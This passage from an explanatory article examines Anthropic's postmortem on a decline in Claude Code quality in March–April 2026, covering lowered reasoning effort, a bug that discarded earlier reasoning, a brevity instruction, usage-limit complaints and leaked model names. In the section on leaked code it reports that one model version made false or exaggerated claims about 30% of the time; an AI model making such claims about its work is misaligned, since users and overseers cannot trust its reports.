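| Instruction to write less | April 16–20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removed by version 2.1.116 |

Anthropic lowered the effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog and later added reminders, but most users stayed on medium. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

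Individual subscribers may have got the high default back later than April 7. VentureBeat reports that the changelog entry for that day listed only Team and Enterprise customers and those who paid through the API or a cloud provider. Nolan reported on April 14 that individual subscribers on the Pro plan couldn't change the setting themselves in Cowork or the desktop app.

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it did something. Resuming a session after an hour's break uses more of the user's allowance because the conversation is no longer in the servers' cache. Anthropic therefore decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made Claude Code drop it on every later turn as well.

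For example, a developer might return from lunch to a session about gift cards. Claude reads the code and works out that it must not rename a database column because the accounting program depends on it. Two turns later, that reasoning has been deleted. Claude can still see the files it read and the edits it made, but not why it left the column alone, so it might rename the column. A new session would work properly until the developer took another long break. Each deletion also kept the servers from reusing their cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowance unusually fast.

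Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most terminal sessions. This also suggests that many terminal users never had the bug. When Anthropic later tested its code review tool on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The instruction to write less set limits of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 for final answers unless a task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic then removed lines of Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who found the instruction still in place after Anthropic said it had removed it.

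Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that neither the API nor the software that runs the models on its servers was affected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted this account and concluded that the complaints were justified but the models were not the cause. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. It promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, test each change to the instructions on every model, and introduce risky changes gradually.

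Some customers were unimpressed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users felt the company had spent weeks implying they were at fault. Kennedy welcomed the explanation but thought a month was too long to wait for it.

### What the postmortem leaves unexplained

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code reasoned less by default from early March. It also explains much of the forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices that people reported in late March and early April, and some of the complaints about usage limits.

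Anthropic's three changes don't explain the start of the decline in Laurenzo's logs. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first change. The symptoms in the logs do "align closely" with the three causes, as InfoQ writes, but the dates don't match. Adaptive thinking is the best candidate because it arrived on February 9, though a change in the team's own work could have had the same effect.

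The postmortem also doesn't mention the turns with no reasoning that Cherny had described two weeks earlier. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the bug may have been responsible, since a session that keeps losing its reasoning could look like one that never reasoned. This is possible because the bug was active at the time, but Cherny wrote that Claude had produced no reasoning on those turns, while the bug as Anthropic describes it deleted reasoning that Claude had already produced. Anthropic may have looked into adaptive thinking and found nothing wrong, or it may have left a smaller problem out of the postmortem.

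Users also made two complaints about cost rather than accuracy. One user studied nearly 120,000 requests and found that from March 6, Claude Code more often cached conversations for five minutes instead of an hour. *Thinking Depth Regression* later attributed the extra cache misses to the bug, but the bug began 20 days after this change, and Anthropic's Jarred Sumner had already confirmed that the change was intentional. Reddit users also complained that Claude Code was handing work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not address this, and that people who run Claude Code automatically might not notice until a later step fails.

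The dates also make the mid-April reports puzzling. When BridgeMind ran its retest and Geeky Gadgets published its article, Anthropic had restored the high default for at least some customers and fixed the bug, and it had not yet added the instruction to write less. If the postmortem is complete, a user with the latest version and high effort should not have had these problems that week. However, many of the complaints covered the previous month, and some people were probably still using an older version or medium effort.

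No public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the weights of Opus 4.6. Scores on BridgeBench's six shared tasks barely changed, Marginlab's tracking results looked normal, and Laurenzo thought the model itself was still capable. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so they can't exclude a small change. The best check would be to send the same tasks to the API many times, at a fixed effort level and on different dates. None of the well-known tests from April is known to have used this method.

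The idea that Anthropic was saving computing power is harder to dismiss. The company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, and on March 26 it made subscribers use up their five-hour limits faster at busy times. It expected about 7% of users to reach a limit they would not have reached before. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand, and Axios reports that Anthropic denied any link between the lower effort and a shortage of computing power. But a model that reasons less is faster for users and cheaper for Anthropic, so the company could have lowered the effort for both reasons. The effect on users would be the same whatever the reason.

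*The Claude Code Nerf* argues that such cuts are inevitable because heavy users cost far more than they pay. It cites Laurenzo's report that one month's usage would have cost $42,121 at public prices, about 105 times the $400 subscription. But that user was running many agents at once, and public prices include the seller's profit. The figure shows why Anthropic might want to limit its heaviest users, but not that it did so by lowering the quality of Claude's work.

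### Opus 4.7 and the model names in the leaked code

The leaked code contained model names, but nothing that readers have connected with a decline in Opus 4.6. *Inside Claude Code* lists Capybara as the codename of a "Claude 4.6 variant" and Numbat as an unreleased model. It doesn't say whether Capybara was Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.6. Undercover mode's instructions also mentioned Opus 4.7.

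The similarity between error rates in the leaked code and BridgeBench's results for Opus 4.6 is almost certainly a coincidence, not proof of the decline. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 8 of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. BridgeBench's two scores for Opus 4.6 imply error rates of 16.7% and, on the retest, 31.7%. But the figures in the code compare two versions of Capybara and were public by March 31, almost two weeks before BridgeMind's retest, whose higher error rate came from added tasks.

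Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that the typical daily pass rate on SWE-Bench-Pro rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, but this result favors Anthropic. Some of the gain may come from settings, because Claude Code now runs Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort by default, a level above the one it uses for other models. Nolan cites a less favorable test by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The reported results do not include Opus 4.6.

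The theory that Opus 4.6 had gotten worse for its successor's benefit turned out to be true in one small way. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before that model's release, and added the instruction to write less because the new model was wordy. Claude Code gave Opus 4.6 the same instruction, and the work of both models got worse. This began two days after Geeky Gadgets published the theory and lasted four days.
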